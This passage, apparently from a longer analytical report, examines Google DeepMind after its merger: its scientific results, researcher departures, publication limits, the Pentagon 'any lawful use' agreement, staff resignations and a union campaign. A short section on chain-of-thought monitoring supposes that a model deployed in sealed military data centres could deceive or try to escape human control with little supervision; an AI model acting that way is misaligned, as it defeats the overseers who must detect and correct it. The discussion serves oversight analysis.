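However, Google was slower than its rivals to make the matter public. Irregular says it told the laboratories in late July. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents over the summer, but Google confirmed its own only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal found out. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president for security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google seems to have handled the problem itself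 better than it handled public disclosure.

### Scientific results

Google DeepMind has produced many scientific results since the merger. The table lists the best-known ones up to mid-2025 and what each was built on.

| Result | Date | What it did | Built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | September 2023 | Judged which of 71 million possible small changes to human proteins are likely to cause disease | AlphaFold |
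| GraphCast | November 2023 | Made ten-day weather forecasts in under a minute | Work DeepMind had first posted in December 2022 |
| GNoME | November 2023 | Predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable | A specialised network for materials |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Predicted how proteins fit together with DNA and possible drugs | AlphaFold, with Isomorphic Labs |
| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | Found better algorithms, including a faster way to multiply certain small grids of numbers | Gemini |
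| AlphaGenome | June 2025 | Predicted how changes in DNA affect the activity of genes | Enformer, a DeepMind model from 2021 |
| Deep Think | July 2025 | Solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gemini |

Most of these are specialised systems that continue research from before the merger. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, whose decisive version they had finished in 2020, three years before the merger.

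The specialised systems also did not need computing on Gemini's scale. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report training AlphaFold on 128 processor cores for about eleven days in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained GraphCast on 32 of Google's chips in about four weeks, as described in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*. A frontier language model takes thousands of chips. The argument that only a union with Google could supply enough computers is strong for Gemini, but it hardly applies to AlphaFold or GraphCast. An independent DeepMind could have rented the computers for those two systems for a tiny part of the $1.5 billion a year in the 2018 term sheet.

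The weather work has also brought some of the most direct benefits. The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind tropical storm model in June 2025, and in that year's Atlantic season the model predicted storms' paths far more accurately than the US government's main weather model. Some of the other results are harder to assess, because a chemist has to make a predicted crystal and find a use for it, and medicines designed with AlphaFold 3 will need years of trials.

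AlphaEvolve and Deep Think are better arguments for the merger, because neither could exist without a powerful general model. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write many versions of a program, tests them automatically, and then uses Gemini to improve the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. It also improved the scheduling of work in Google's data centres, which freed about 0.7% of the company's computing power. The scheduling improvement is a good example of the "feedback loop" between research and products, though Google was the immediate beneficiary.

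Deep Think shows how quickly general models were overtaking specialised ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried the Olympiad's problems with two systems built for mathematics, which took up to three days on some of them and earned the equivalent of a silver medal. A year later Deep Think, a version of Gemini, reached gold-medal standard in the four and a half hours that human contestants get. But OpenAI achieved the same score with a general model that month, so the result needed a very large budget, but that budget didn't have to be Google's.

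Hassabis can reasonably answer that the larger benefit is still to come. If one general model can do research in any field, building it may be worth more than another dozen systems like AlphaFold. Gemini 4 shows signs of this. In October, Carbon came first on a set of 70 research tasks that require a model to run scientific software by itself. But these tasks are still exercises set by people, and Google's rivals are building the same sort of model. Science was also the main purpose of the founders' 2017 plan, so an independent DeepMind would have been more likely to deliver scientific progress than anything else promised in 2023.

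## How research staff responded: publication limits, workload and departures

Most of the people behind DeepMind's scientific results had joined a laboratory where they could ignore Google's products. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and that "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This is slightly exaggerated, since some DeepMind teams had always worked for Google, but it fairly describes what happened to many other staff.

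### Publishing less

Researchers build their reputations on papers, and the freedom to publish was one of the main attractions of the old DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made publishing harder. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the newspaper, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan adds that the rules put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers also found it harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products.

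Google had an obvious reason to keep its techniques from competitors, since OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer, which Google researchers had invented. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. Neither point answers the complaint about product weaknesses, because blocking a paper about a model's faults hides them from the people who use the model.

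Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that makes AI for scientific research, told The Next Web that an era of openness was over. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. But the embargo applied to generative AI, and DeepMind announced AlphaGenome, its model for interpreting DNA, two months later. The rules probably affected language-model researchers much more than biologists, though by then DeepMind was moving some of its biologists to language models.

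### The end of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold. Most of the original authors had changed jobs inside the company during the previous year, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some now worked on projects built around Gemini, and others on enzymes, genomics or nuclear fusion, or at Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left altogether. (Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, puts the number at 13 of the 29 authors of the AlphaFold 2 paper, which is a much larger share. The Financial Times counted only full-time staff and looked at more than one paper. Zeki may also have counted people who moved to Isomorphic.)

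Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science team, told the Financial Times that for nine years the laboratory had organised its science around grand challenges, each with a concrete goal. He said the strategy had "evolved", and that DeepMind was now also building Gemini-based systems that could assist scientists in any field and eventually automate parts of their work.

Outside biologists took the breakup of the AlphaFold team calmly. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, John Moult, who co-founded the contest in which AlphaFold 2 proved itself in 2020, said DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had succeeded. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Other groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold, and the free database is still online.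 DeepMind said many of the moves were more than a year old.

This is a good defence of ending the project, but it doesn't explain where some of the researchers went next. When DeepMind retired AlphaGo, its builders could return to other scientific questions. In early 2026 John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and his colleague Jonas Adler joined "Code Strike", an internal group for improving Google's coding models. There was still plenty of biology to do. For example, nobody is yet good at predicting the proteins Moult mentioned, which switch between several shapes as they work. Whether Jumper asked to join the coding group is not public, and he may have found the problem interesting. Even so, a laboratory that chose its projects for their scientific value would probably not have put a chemistry laureate on coding tools.

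Scientific American also mentions reports that giving AlphaFold away caused friction inside Google, because it brought the company prestige but little revenue. Hassabis remembers Google's executives agreeing to the idea at once. Both accounts can be true if the executives agreed and others at the company resented it later.

One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is badly underperforming, the company usually responds with a huge reorganisation and moves computing power to the problem. In 2026 the underperforming area was coding. Google does not publish how it divides its chips between Gemini and science, so these shifts are harder to trace than staff moves, and outsiders cannot tell how much computing power the scientists lost.

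### Non-competes, long weeks and the pull of California

Researchers in Britain who disliked these changes could not always go straight to a competitor. DeepMind's contracts barred some of them, especially those working on Gemini, from joining a rival for months after they resigned, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Some senior researchers faced a year of garden leave, during which the company kept paying them but they could not take another job. "That's forever in AI," one former employee told Business Insider. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, publicly criticised the practice. Google told Business Insider it used such clauses selectively.

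Most people would not consider a year of paid leave a hardship, and someone who knows how the next Gemini works could save a competitor months of work. But the clauses were a particular grievance in London because California does not enforce most non-competes, so a colleague doing the same work in Mountain View could resign and start at OpenAI the following week. The publication embargo made the wait worse, since a researcher on garden leave might have no recent papers to show a new employer.

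The work had also become more tiring. An engineer told Nolan in August 2026 that they had worked 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time", and that people burn out when their managers treat every week as an emergency. Google replied that AI was intensely competitive, which explains the long hours without contradicting them. It also pointed to researchers who had said publicly that they were excited about their work.

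Morale was low by then. Current and former staff told Nolan that having to catch up for the second time in under five years had discouraged people. Company sources told Axios that low morale was part of the reason Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. The delay probably lowered morale further.

London staff also described a "background pressure" of work moving to Mountain View, although Google denied that power was shifting there. When Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory from California in August, some employees wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave the company. A former employee told Nolan that Hassabis was "known but not seen", and less inspiring than Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

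### Who left

Google's spokesperson said that people in the industry often change companies and that Google wanted staff who shared DeepMind's mission. Zeki's figures, which Nolan published in August 2026, suggest more than ordinary turnover. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all the researcher and engineer hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%.

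These figures probably exaggerate the decline. Zeki relies on public information and starts its comparison in the quarter of the merger. If it counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals when they changed the employer on their profiles, the first ratio is far too high. A company's share of hiring can also fall just because new competitors start hiring, as Anthropic and the French company Mistral did in Europe.

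DeepMind probably still gained specialists in language models and multimodal systems over the past year, although Zeki reports a net loss of expertise in these areas. Zeki bases that finding on specialists making up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. If two people joined for each one who left, 100 departures would have removed about 19 specialists, and 200 arrivals would have added about 31. The figures don't measure how good these specialists were, and several of the people who left in 2026 were among the best in the world.

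| Who left | When the news came out | Where they went | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Silver | 30 January 2026 | Founded Ineffable Intelligence in London | Wanted to pursue learning by trial and error |
| Noam Shazeer | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI | None |
| John Jumper | 19 June 2026 | Anthropic | None |
| Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel | Shortly after Jumper | Anthropic | None reported |
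| Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le | 5 August 2026 | Founded Discovery Loop | Dean wanted more freedom to put science before profit |

The people who left to start companies gave scientific reasons for leaving, while those who joined competitors gave none. The two groups may really have differed, but founders also need to persuade investors and recruits that they have a new idea, while someone joining a rival gains nothing by criticising a former employer.

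Silver is the clearest example of a scientist leaving to pursue a scientific idea. He was one of DeepMind's first employees, played a central part in AlphaGo, and had worked there for nearly thirteen years when *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) first reported his departure. Google called his contributions "invaluable". According to The Decoder, he thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. He is pursuing reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, as AlphaGo did. DeepMind preferred this method before ChatGPT.

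Two other DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, had left in 2024 to found Reflection AI. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo with Silver.

But Silver stayed in commercial AI. Fortune (2026) lists Ineffable among new laboratories that want to build superintelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first round from investors who will expect a return. Silver disagreed with the big laboratories about how to reach very powerful AI, and he needed his own company to test whether he was right.

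Shazeer's career fits even less well with the story of scientists escaping from products. After Google declined to release his chatbot Meena, he left to start Character.AI, a chatbot company. In August 2024 Google struck a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI to get him and some of his researchers back, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. Less than two years later he went to OpenAI to lead its research on model architecture. In his announcement, reproduced in Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026), he called the decision difficult and praised his colleagues at Google.

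Jumper's departure came a day later, and his reasons are more ambiguous. He thanked Hassabis for letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after he finished his PhD, and said he would take time to recharge before starting at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. He had spent his last months at Google working on coding. Anthropic was meanwhile expanding in biology. In April it had paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees, and it had launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery. Neither Jumper nor Anthropic said what he would do there. He quite possibly moved to Anthropic, which has fewer other sources of income than Google, to get back to science.

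### Discovery Loop

Dean gave the most explicit reason for leaving. He had been at Google for 27 years, but the merger had taken away most of his staff. He told the New York Times, as quoted by Axios, that his new company, Discovery Loop, might make decisions that did not serve its purely financial interests. It is a public benefit corporation, which makes such decisions easier to defend. But that status does not make investors patient, and shareholders normally still elect the directors.

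In December 2026, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion, or about $28 million for each of its 43 employees. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. Alphabet also took part, as did more than 200 individuals, including Hinton, whose 2012 auction had helped persuade Hassabis to sell DeepMind.

Dean and Silver together raised $2.3 billion in a single year. When DeepMind's founders were planning to leave Google, the only large pledge they are known to have secured was Hoffman's $1 billion. By 2026 well-known researchers could evidently leave Google and raise large sums, but this is weak evidence of what the founders could have raised in 2018, when investors had not yet seen ChatGPT.

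Dean wrote that Discovery Loop wanted to bring the benefits of science to the world "much faster", so it is not a return to slow, open-ended science. The company had already run more than 5,000 automated loops, in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure, and had shown early results to a few companies. Dean also reported that its staff were at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but did not say how this was measured. He seems to have wanted to escape the financial duties of a public company more than the pace of work there.

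### Why they left

According to Zeki, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These three companies, which together took 60% of the leavers, were at least as commercial as Google, so a wish to escape commerce can explain only a minority of the departures. Anthropic and OpenAI are also secretive about how they train their best models, so few people can have gone there mainly to publish more.

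Lost freedom may still have contributed to departures indirectly. The old DeepMind could keep people who might have earned more elsewhere because it offered them freedom that other companies did not. Once it asked them to spend long weeks on a commercial model and hold back their papers, it was much like its competitors, and they had less reason to turn down a better offer. Tom Hurd, who founded Zeki, noted that the laboratory began losing its hiring advantage at about the time it tightened its publication rules. The timing is suggestive, but Meta and others were also making very large offers in 2025.

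The simplest explanation for the departures is money. Staff told Nolan that engineers were racing to join OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, hoping to become very rich. Alphabet could not offer that chance because it was already one of the most valuable companies in the world. Google responded with large retention and equity bonuses for some people. Independence might not have helped, because the founders had settled on a company limited by guarantee, which could not have issued shares.

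A fifth of those who left went to Meta, which attracted them with cash-heavy offers. Shares do not explain these moves, because Meta has been a public company since 2012. Fortune (2026) called money the simplest possible explanation for Shazeer's and Jumper's departures too, though neither can have needed it. For people like them, the quality of their colleagues and the chance to work on the best model may matter more.

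That points to Google's weakness in coding. Bloomberg had reported that DeepMind employees and executives were worried that Google had no clear coding product for businesses, and in June both Shazeer and Jumper chose companies that were ahead in coding. But Silver's departure became public in January, two months after Gemini 3 had beaten every rival, so he was hardly leaving a failing laboratory. The autumn of 2026 is a better test, because Gemini 4 put Google back among the leaders. Departures should have slowed after September if frustration was the main cause, but changed little if people were leaving for money or scientific freedom. Zeki's figures stop in August, so they can't show whether departures slowed.

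Burnout probably made people more willing to leave, but it is a poor explanation of where they went, since OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same race and an exhausted engineer would not expect a rest at either. Money and the wish to be on a winning team seem the most likely reasons for most moves to competitors. Scientific freedom better explains why a few people founded new companies, including some who had made DeepMind and Google Brain famous.

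### The case for staying

Far more people stayed than left, and new ones kept joining, though the departures get most of the attention. Zeki found that DeepMind was gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science, which suggests that Google had not simply given up on research.

There were reasonable arguments for staying. Axios notes that Google's profits had let DeepMind's scientists do speculative work without worrying much about revenue. A start-up that depends on investors' money cannot promise that for long. Scientists who believed in Kohli's new strategy also had a practical reason to stay, because building a general research system takes computing power that Google has and most universities lack.

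A researcher who improved Gemini in late 2026 could also affect more than a billion people within weeks, an audience few scientific papers have ever had. Some of the work was still free to outsiders. According to The Next Web, Google built Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download, from the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3. An engineer who cared more about people using the work than about publishing it may have been better off than at the old DeepMind. Anyone who joined after 2023 knew that the laboratory made products, so they had less reason to feel that Google had changed the job.

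## How safety and ethics staff responded: letters, resignations and a union

Some employees objected more to how Google used their work, particularly for the American and Israeli armed forces, than to their pay or workload. Between 2024 and 2026 they signed letters, lobbied executives, resigned publicly and asked Google to recognise a union.

### Fear and hope in April 2023

Safety researchers feared that the merger would create a single large laboratory that built stronger models sooner, and that its competitors would hurry to keep up. But they also hoped that DeepMind's leaders would gain influence inside Google. Hassabis and Legg had worried about the dangers of AGI since before they founded the company, and their organisation would now include Brain's researchers.

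The fear was justified, since OpenAI did hurry when Gemini overtook it in late 2025. The hope was harder to test because, although Hassabis gained a great deal of authority in the two years after the merger, outsiders could judge how he would use it only when his principles openly conflicted with Google's interests.

The same hope gave safety researchers inside the company a reason to stay. They can study Google's newest models before outsiders can, and persuade colleagues to adopt what they learn. For example, they can work on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a problem before answering, which is an imperfect but very useful guide to what the model is trying to do. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner expects that any credible argument for the safety of Google's models will rely heavily on such monitoring. If everyone who cares about it resigned,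 Google would still build the models, but fewer people would check them.

Staying to influence a company's decisions, often called keeping a seat at the table, makes sense if the staff who stay sometimes get their way. Turner thinks the dispute over military contracts showed that they do not.

### The end of the weapons pledge

Many of the early objections concerned Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract does not let either company refuse service to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's face-detection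 and object-tracking tools.

On 16 May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter, revealed by Time magazine that August, urging the company to end its contracts with military organisations. The signers made up about 5% of the laboratory's staff, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They argued that the contracts broke Google's AI Principles, and they wanted a new governance body to keep DeepMind's technology away from military customers. Google did not end the contracts, and nine months after the letter it removed the principle the signers had relied on.

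Google adopted the AI Principles in 2018, after the protests over Project Maven. They listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons mainly meant to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. According to Turner, the list led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list. Hassabis and James Manyika defended the new principles in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together.

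Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed. According to Turner, Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, and that a promise to weigh each case rules nothing out. Hassabis could reply that no list written in 2018 could have anticipated the war in Ukraine or the present rivalry with China, but that would be a reason to change the principles and wouldn't justify telling employees they were the same.

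The deletion started the campaign for a union at DeepMind, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). An employee told WIRED that when they joined, the laboratory had "made a big deal about the principles, the red lines".

### The Pentagon agreement

On 9 January 2026 the US Department of Defense gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic's existing contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When Anthropic refused to drop those limits, the department labelled it a supply chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court.

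Google accepted the Pentagon's terms in late April. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Breese says that this covers mission planning and weapons targeting. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms, and *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the Pentagon named eight companies in its announcement of 1 May.

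The word "lawful" rules out less than it seems to. Turner points out that Congress did not write American surveillance law with AI in mind, so the government can legally use a model to draw conclusions about huge numbers of people. He says the law also permits autonomous weapons. Jenn Crider, a Google spokeswoman, said the company still held that AI "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner says that the agreement also uses the words "should not" and that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

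Google might also be unable to tell whether the Pentagon respected these limits. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto uses of its models and only limited knowledge of how the Pentagon was deploying them. (Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces much of the BBC's report.) Managers had assured staff that the military would only send requests to Gemini through an interface, which suggests that Google could inspect them. Turner guesses that Google instead installs its servers inside a sealed military data centre, with no connection back to the company.

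If he is right, the agreement undermines Google's new test for military work, because nobody can weigh the benefits and harms of uses they cannot see. It also creates a problem for AGI safety. By default, no trained staff in a sealed data centre would read the model's chain of thought for signs of deception. If a model tried to escape human control, its supervision would be weakest where it had access to powerful decision-makers. The founders would have recognised this danger, and many safety researchers joined DeepMind to prevent it. The military could train its own overseers, and Turner hopes it will.

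### Six hundred signatures

More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter to Pichai against the agreement when newspapers first reported it on 27 April, and the total soon passed 600. According to Quartz (2026), more than 18 signers were senior staff, including vice presidents. The signers asked Google to refuse all classified work because they thought nothing less could guarantee that it would have no part in serious harm. They also asked Google to disclose its existing defence contracts. Turner signed, although he would have set a different limit on the work Google should refuse.

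News of the deal came out within about a day of the letter. Google never announced it internally, and Turner learned of it from a chat group at 11:45 p.m. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, several resigned, and Google gave up the contract. The 2026 letter had less than a sixth as many signatures. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their bargaining position. Refusing the Pentagon had also become more dangerous for Google, because the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic, so even a petition as large as the one in 2018 might have failed.

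### The case for the contracts

Google says publicly that it is proud to support national security alongside other leading laboratories and cloud companies. It told the BBC that it has a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, which includes checking them against its AI Principles and acceptable-use rules. Hassabis has argued that Google needs to work with governments for democratic values to prevail. Leaders have told staff that Israel uses their work only for administrative purposes. One employee replied in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* that even administrative help makes a military campaign cheaper and faster.

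If Google had refused, the Pentagon could also have bought from another company, and Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied it anyway. He accepts that some military work is legitimate, and his proposal would have allowed missile defence. His disagreement with Google is therefore narrower than it first appears. He wanted limits that Google could enforce, but Google settled for a statement of what should not happen.

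Google's internal review sometimes stops a project. Around the time of the agreement, the company withdrew from bidding for a military drone contract after an ethics review. Turner calls this a good sign but notes that the purpose of a drone contract is clear from the start. Under an agreement for any lawful use, reviewers could not tell from the contract what the technology was for.

About 95% of DeepMind's staff did not sign the 2024 letter, but that figure is a poor measure of support for the contracts because people had different reasons for not signing. Employees who have no objection to the contracts may well be the majority, though they rarely say so in public, and Google said in November that it had also listened to employees who opposed the union. A person who believes that elected governments, not engineers, should decide how to defend a country has a respectable reason not to sign.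 Others seem to have given up. One summed up their attitude as "it's a big company. What do you expect to change?" Still others kept quiet because they were afraid. Employees told the BBC that their contracts forbade public criticism of the company, and Liguori described colleagues who worried about retaliation.

### Turner's attempt to use one person's leverage

Unlike the letter-writers, Turner concentrated on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. He thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, because its AI work depended on a few people who were very hard to replace. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and Legg had all signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that an agreement allowing any lawful use would oblige Dean to leave, and that the prospect of losing him might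 sway Pichai.

At the end of February, Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a private petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March, Dean and 18 people from Google DeepMind signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Turner had recruited eight of the 18, and had asked Dean to sign. (It isn't clear whether the 18 include Dean.)

The New York Times reported on 18 March that the brief had added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about Google, which was not quite the effect its signers wanted. The officials remembered Maven and feared that the company might back out again. There is no sign that staff pressure made Google less willing to sell. It may have delayed the agreement by some weeks, as Turner believes, but the two sides then signed it.

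By then Turner had written the 25-page proposal that he later sent to Hassabis. Under it, Google's chief scientist would have appointed a seven-member Review Body to examine sensitive contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud division. The body would have advised the chief scientist and Pichai in private and could have delayed a deal by up to ten days. Pichai could have overruled it, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would have listed each time he did. Closing the body would have required advance notice and disclosure of any breaches it had found.

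The design was modest, closer to the old health panel than to the board DeepMind's founders had wanted, and Turner deliberately made it easy to accept. He discussed it with Dean over lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead it, but Dean did not take up the idea. Hassabis passed it to policy staff in April. Some of them seemed enthusiastic but told Turner that he would hear nothing for months.

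The proposal also had a weakness, because it depended entirely on the chief scientist choosing good reviewers. Turner had designed the role for one trusted man, Dean, who left Google within five months, in August. Turner praised Dean for honouring the 2018 pledge but admitted that nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon. A news report that Turner quotes says Dean's team wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up.

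Turner resigned in June. He could not see what the people who stayed had influenced. He argued that Google had faced perhaps its clearest ethical test ever, past or future, over Gemini, and that the people with a say in the decision had not won a single binding term. He added that when safety-minded leaders stay after their employer crosses the clearest line they have set, everyone else learns to discount their next promise.

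The first argument for staying is strong but not conclusive. Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, and the drone withdrawal suggests that somebody at Google could still say no. Turner himself knew of one senior person who worked hard to stop the deal. But it is very hard for an outsider to detect influence that leaves no trace in the contract, so people who defend staying have to ask for a good deal of trust. Kirsch reached a similar conclusion in "Trust is not Governance", an essay he wrote while he still worked at DeepMind.

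The second argument applies only to the people who made the pledge. A junior safety researcher who works on detecting deception in models and never promised anything about weapons does not break a promise by staying. For that person, the question is whether the work does more good inside Google than elsewhere. The Pentagon agreement matters to that question mainly because some of Google's models will now run where Google cannot monitor them.

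### Resignations and the lifetime gag

When Turner published his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Mayrhofer said that management had "lost its moral compass". According to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026), he described himself as a pacifist and complained that nobody was discussing the agreement inside the company.

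More people left in the autumn. Kirsch resigned in early October, telling the BBC that Google's governance was not good enough for deploying AI in classified settings, or for developing superintelligence safely later. Liguori resigned on 20 October. The BBC spoke to several other workers who had recently resigned, or were about to, over Google DeepMind's military contracts.

Liguori had joined in May 2023, the month after the merger, and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. Breese reports that she knew nothing about Nimbus until she learned of it during maternity leave. When she returned in August 2025, she asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking its rules on aggressive language. The day after the Pentagon agreement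 became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned. In her farewell letter, quoted by Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she also raised concerns beyond the military, writing that racing to deploy AI agents in the present state of society was "a terrible idea".

None of these resignations changed a military contract. A DeepMind employee told the BBC that people who had signed up for the original mission could leave, but others at the start of their careers were ready to replace them.

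Liguori did win a change to Google's employment contracts. Hers forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and she made that clause public along with her reasons for leaving. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that she found no other frontier laboratory with so strict a rule. British researchers checked their own contracts and protested. On 5 November, *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that new employees would no longer face the restriction, though existing contracts stayed the same. That week a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. By December, according to Steinhorn, Google was considering changing the existing contracts too.

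This is the clearest concession staff won in the dispute, and it matters for safety as well as for the argument about war. British law already protected some whistleblowers, such as those who report a crime or a danger to health, but it might not have protected a researcher who merely thought that Google was testing its models badly. Such a person can now leave and say so with much less fear of a lawsuit. Google could make the concession easily because it gave up no revenue and no control over what it builds.

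### How the union campaign has proceeded

DeepMind employees chose the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as their joint representatives. The CWU first held a vote among its members at the laboratory, and 98% supported seeking recognition, which in Britain allows a union to bargain for a whole group of staff, including those who have not joined. The vote excluded non-members, and the union does not seem to have published its membership figures, so the result is weak evidence of what most employees wanted.

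On 5 May 2026 the unions asked Google to recognise them as representing about 1,000 staff tied to the London office. They gave Google ten working days to agree or to accept mediated talks. Their members wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the deleted pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also wanted an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. Some staff around the world were considering "research strikes", in which they would keep working but avoid anything likely to improve Gemini significantly.

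Google rejected the DeepMind UK staff's move to unionise on 20 May. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson declining to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". But Google offered to meet through ACAS, a public body that helps employers and unions reach agreement but cannot impose a settlement.

Several meetings followed and did not go well. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and kept its communication with staff and unions open.

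On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The committee normally accepts an application only if at least a tenth of the proposed group are already union members. It then decides who belongs to the group, known as the bargaining unit. If most of the unit are members, the committee can usually declare the union recognised without a vote. Otherwise it orders a ballot of everyone in the unit. DeepMind's organisers expect a ballot, which suggests that fewer than half of their colleagues have joined.

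Defining the bargaining unit can take time and affect the result. The CWU's technology branch is also seeking recognition for the British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The two sides could not agree on whether to include managers, so the question went to the committee for a hearing, as Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes. WIRED describes the DeepMind unit as roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn puts it at 1,200. If Google persuaded the committee to add several hundred people whom the unions had never tried to recruit, the ballot would be harder to win.

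A recent change in the law helps the unions. They used to need a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of the whole unit, which would have been 480 of 1,200 people. Now they need only the majority. If 601 people voted, 301 would be enough. The organisers still want more than half of the office to take part, presumably because Google would find it easier to ignore a union that only a quarter of the staff had voted for.

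Another new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces. Google has agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross in London, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). Access is much less than recognition and does not settle the claim by the CWU and Unite.
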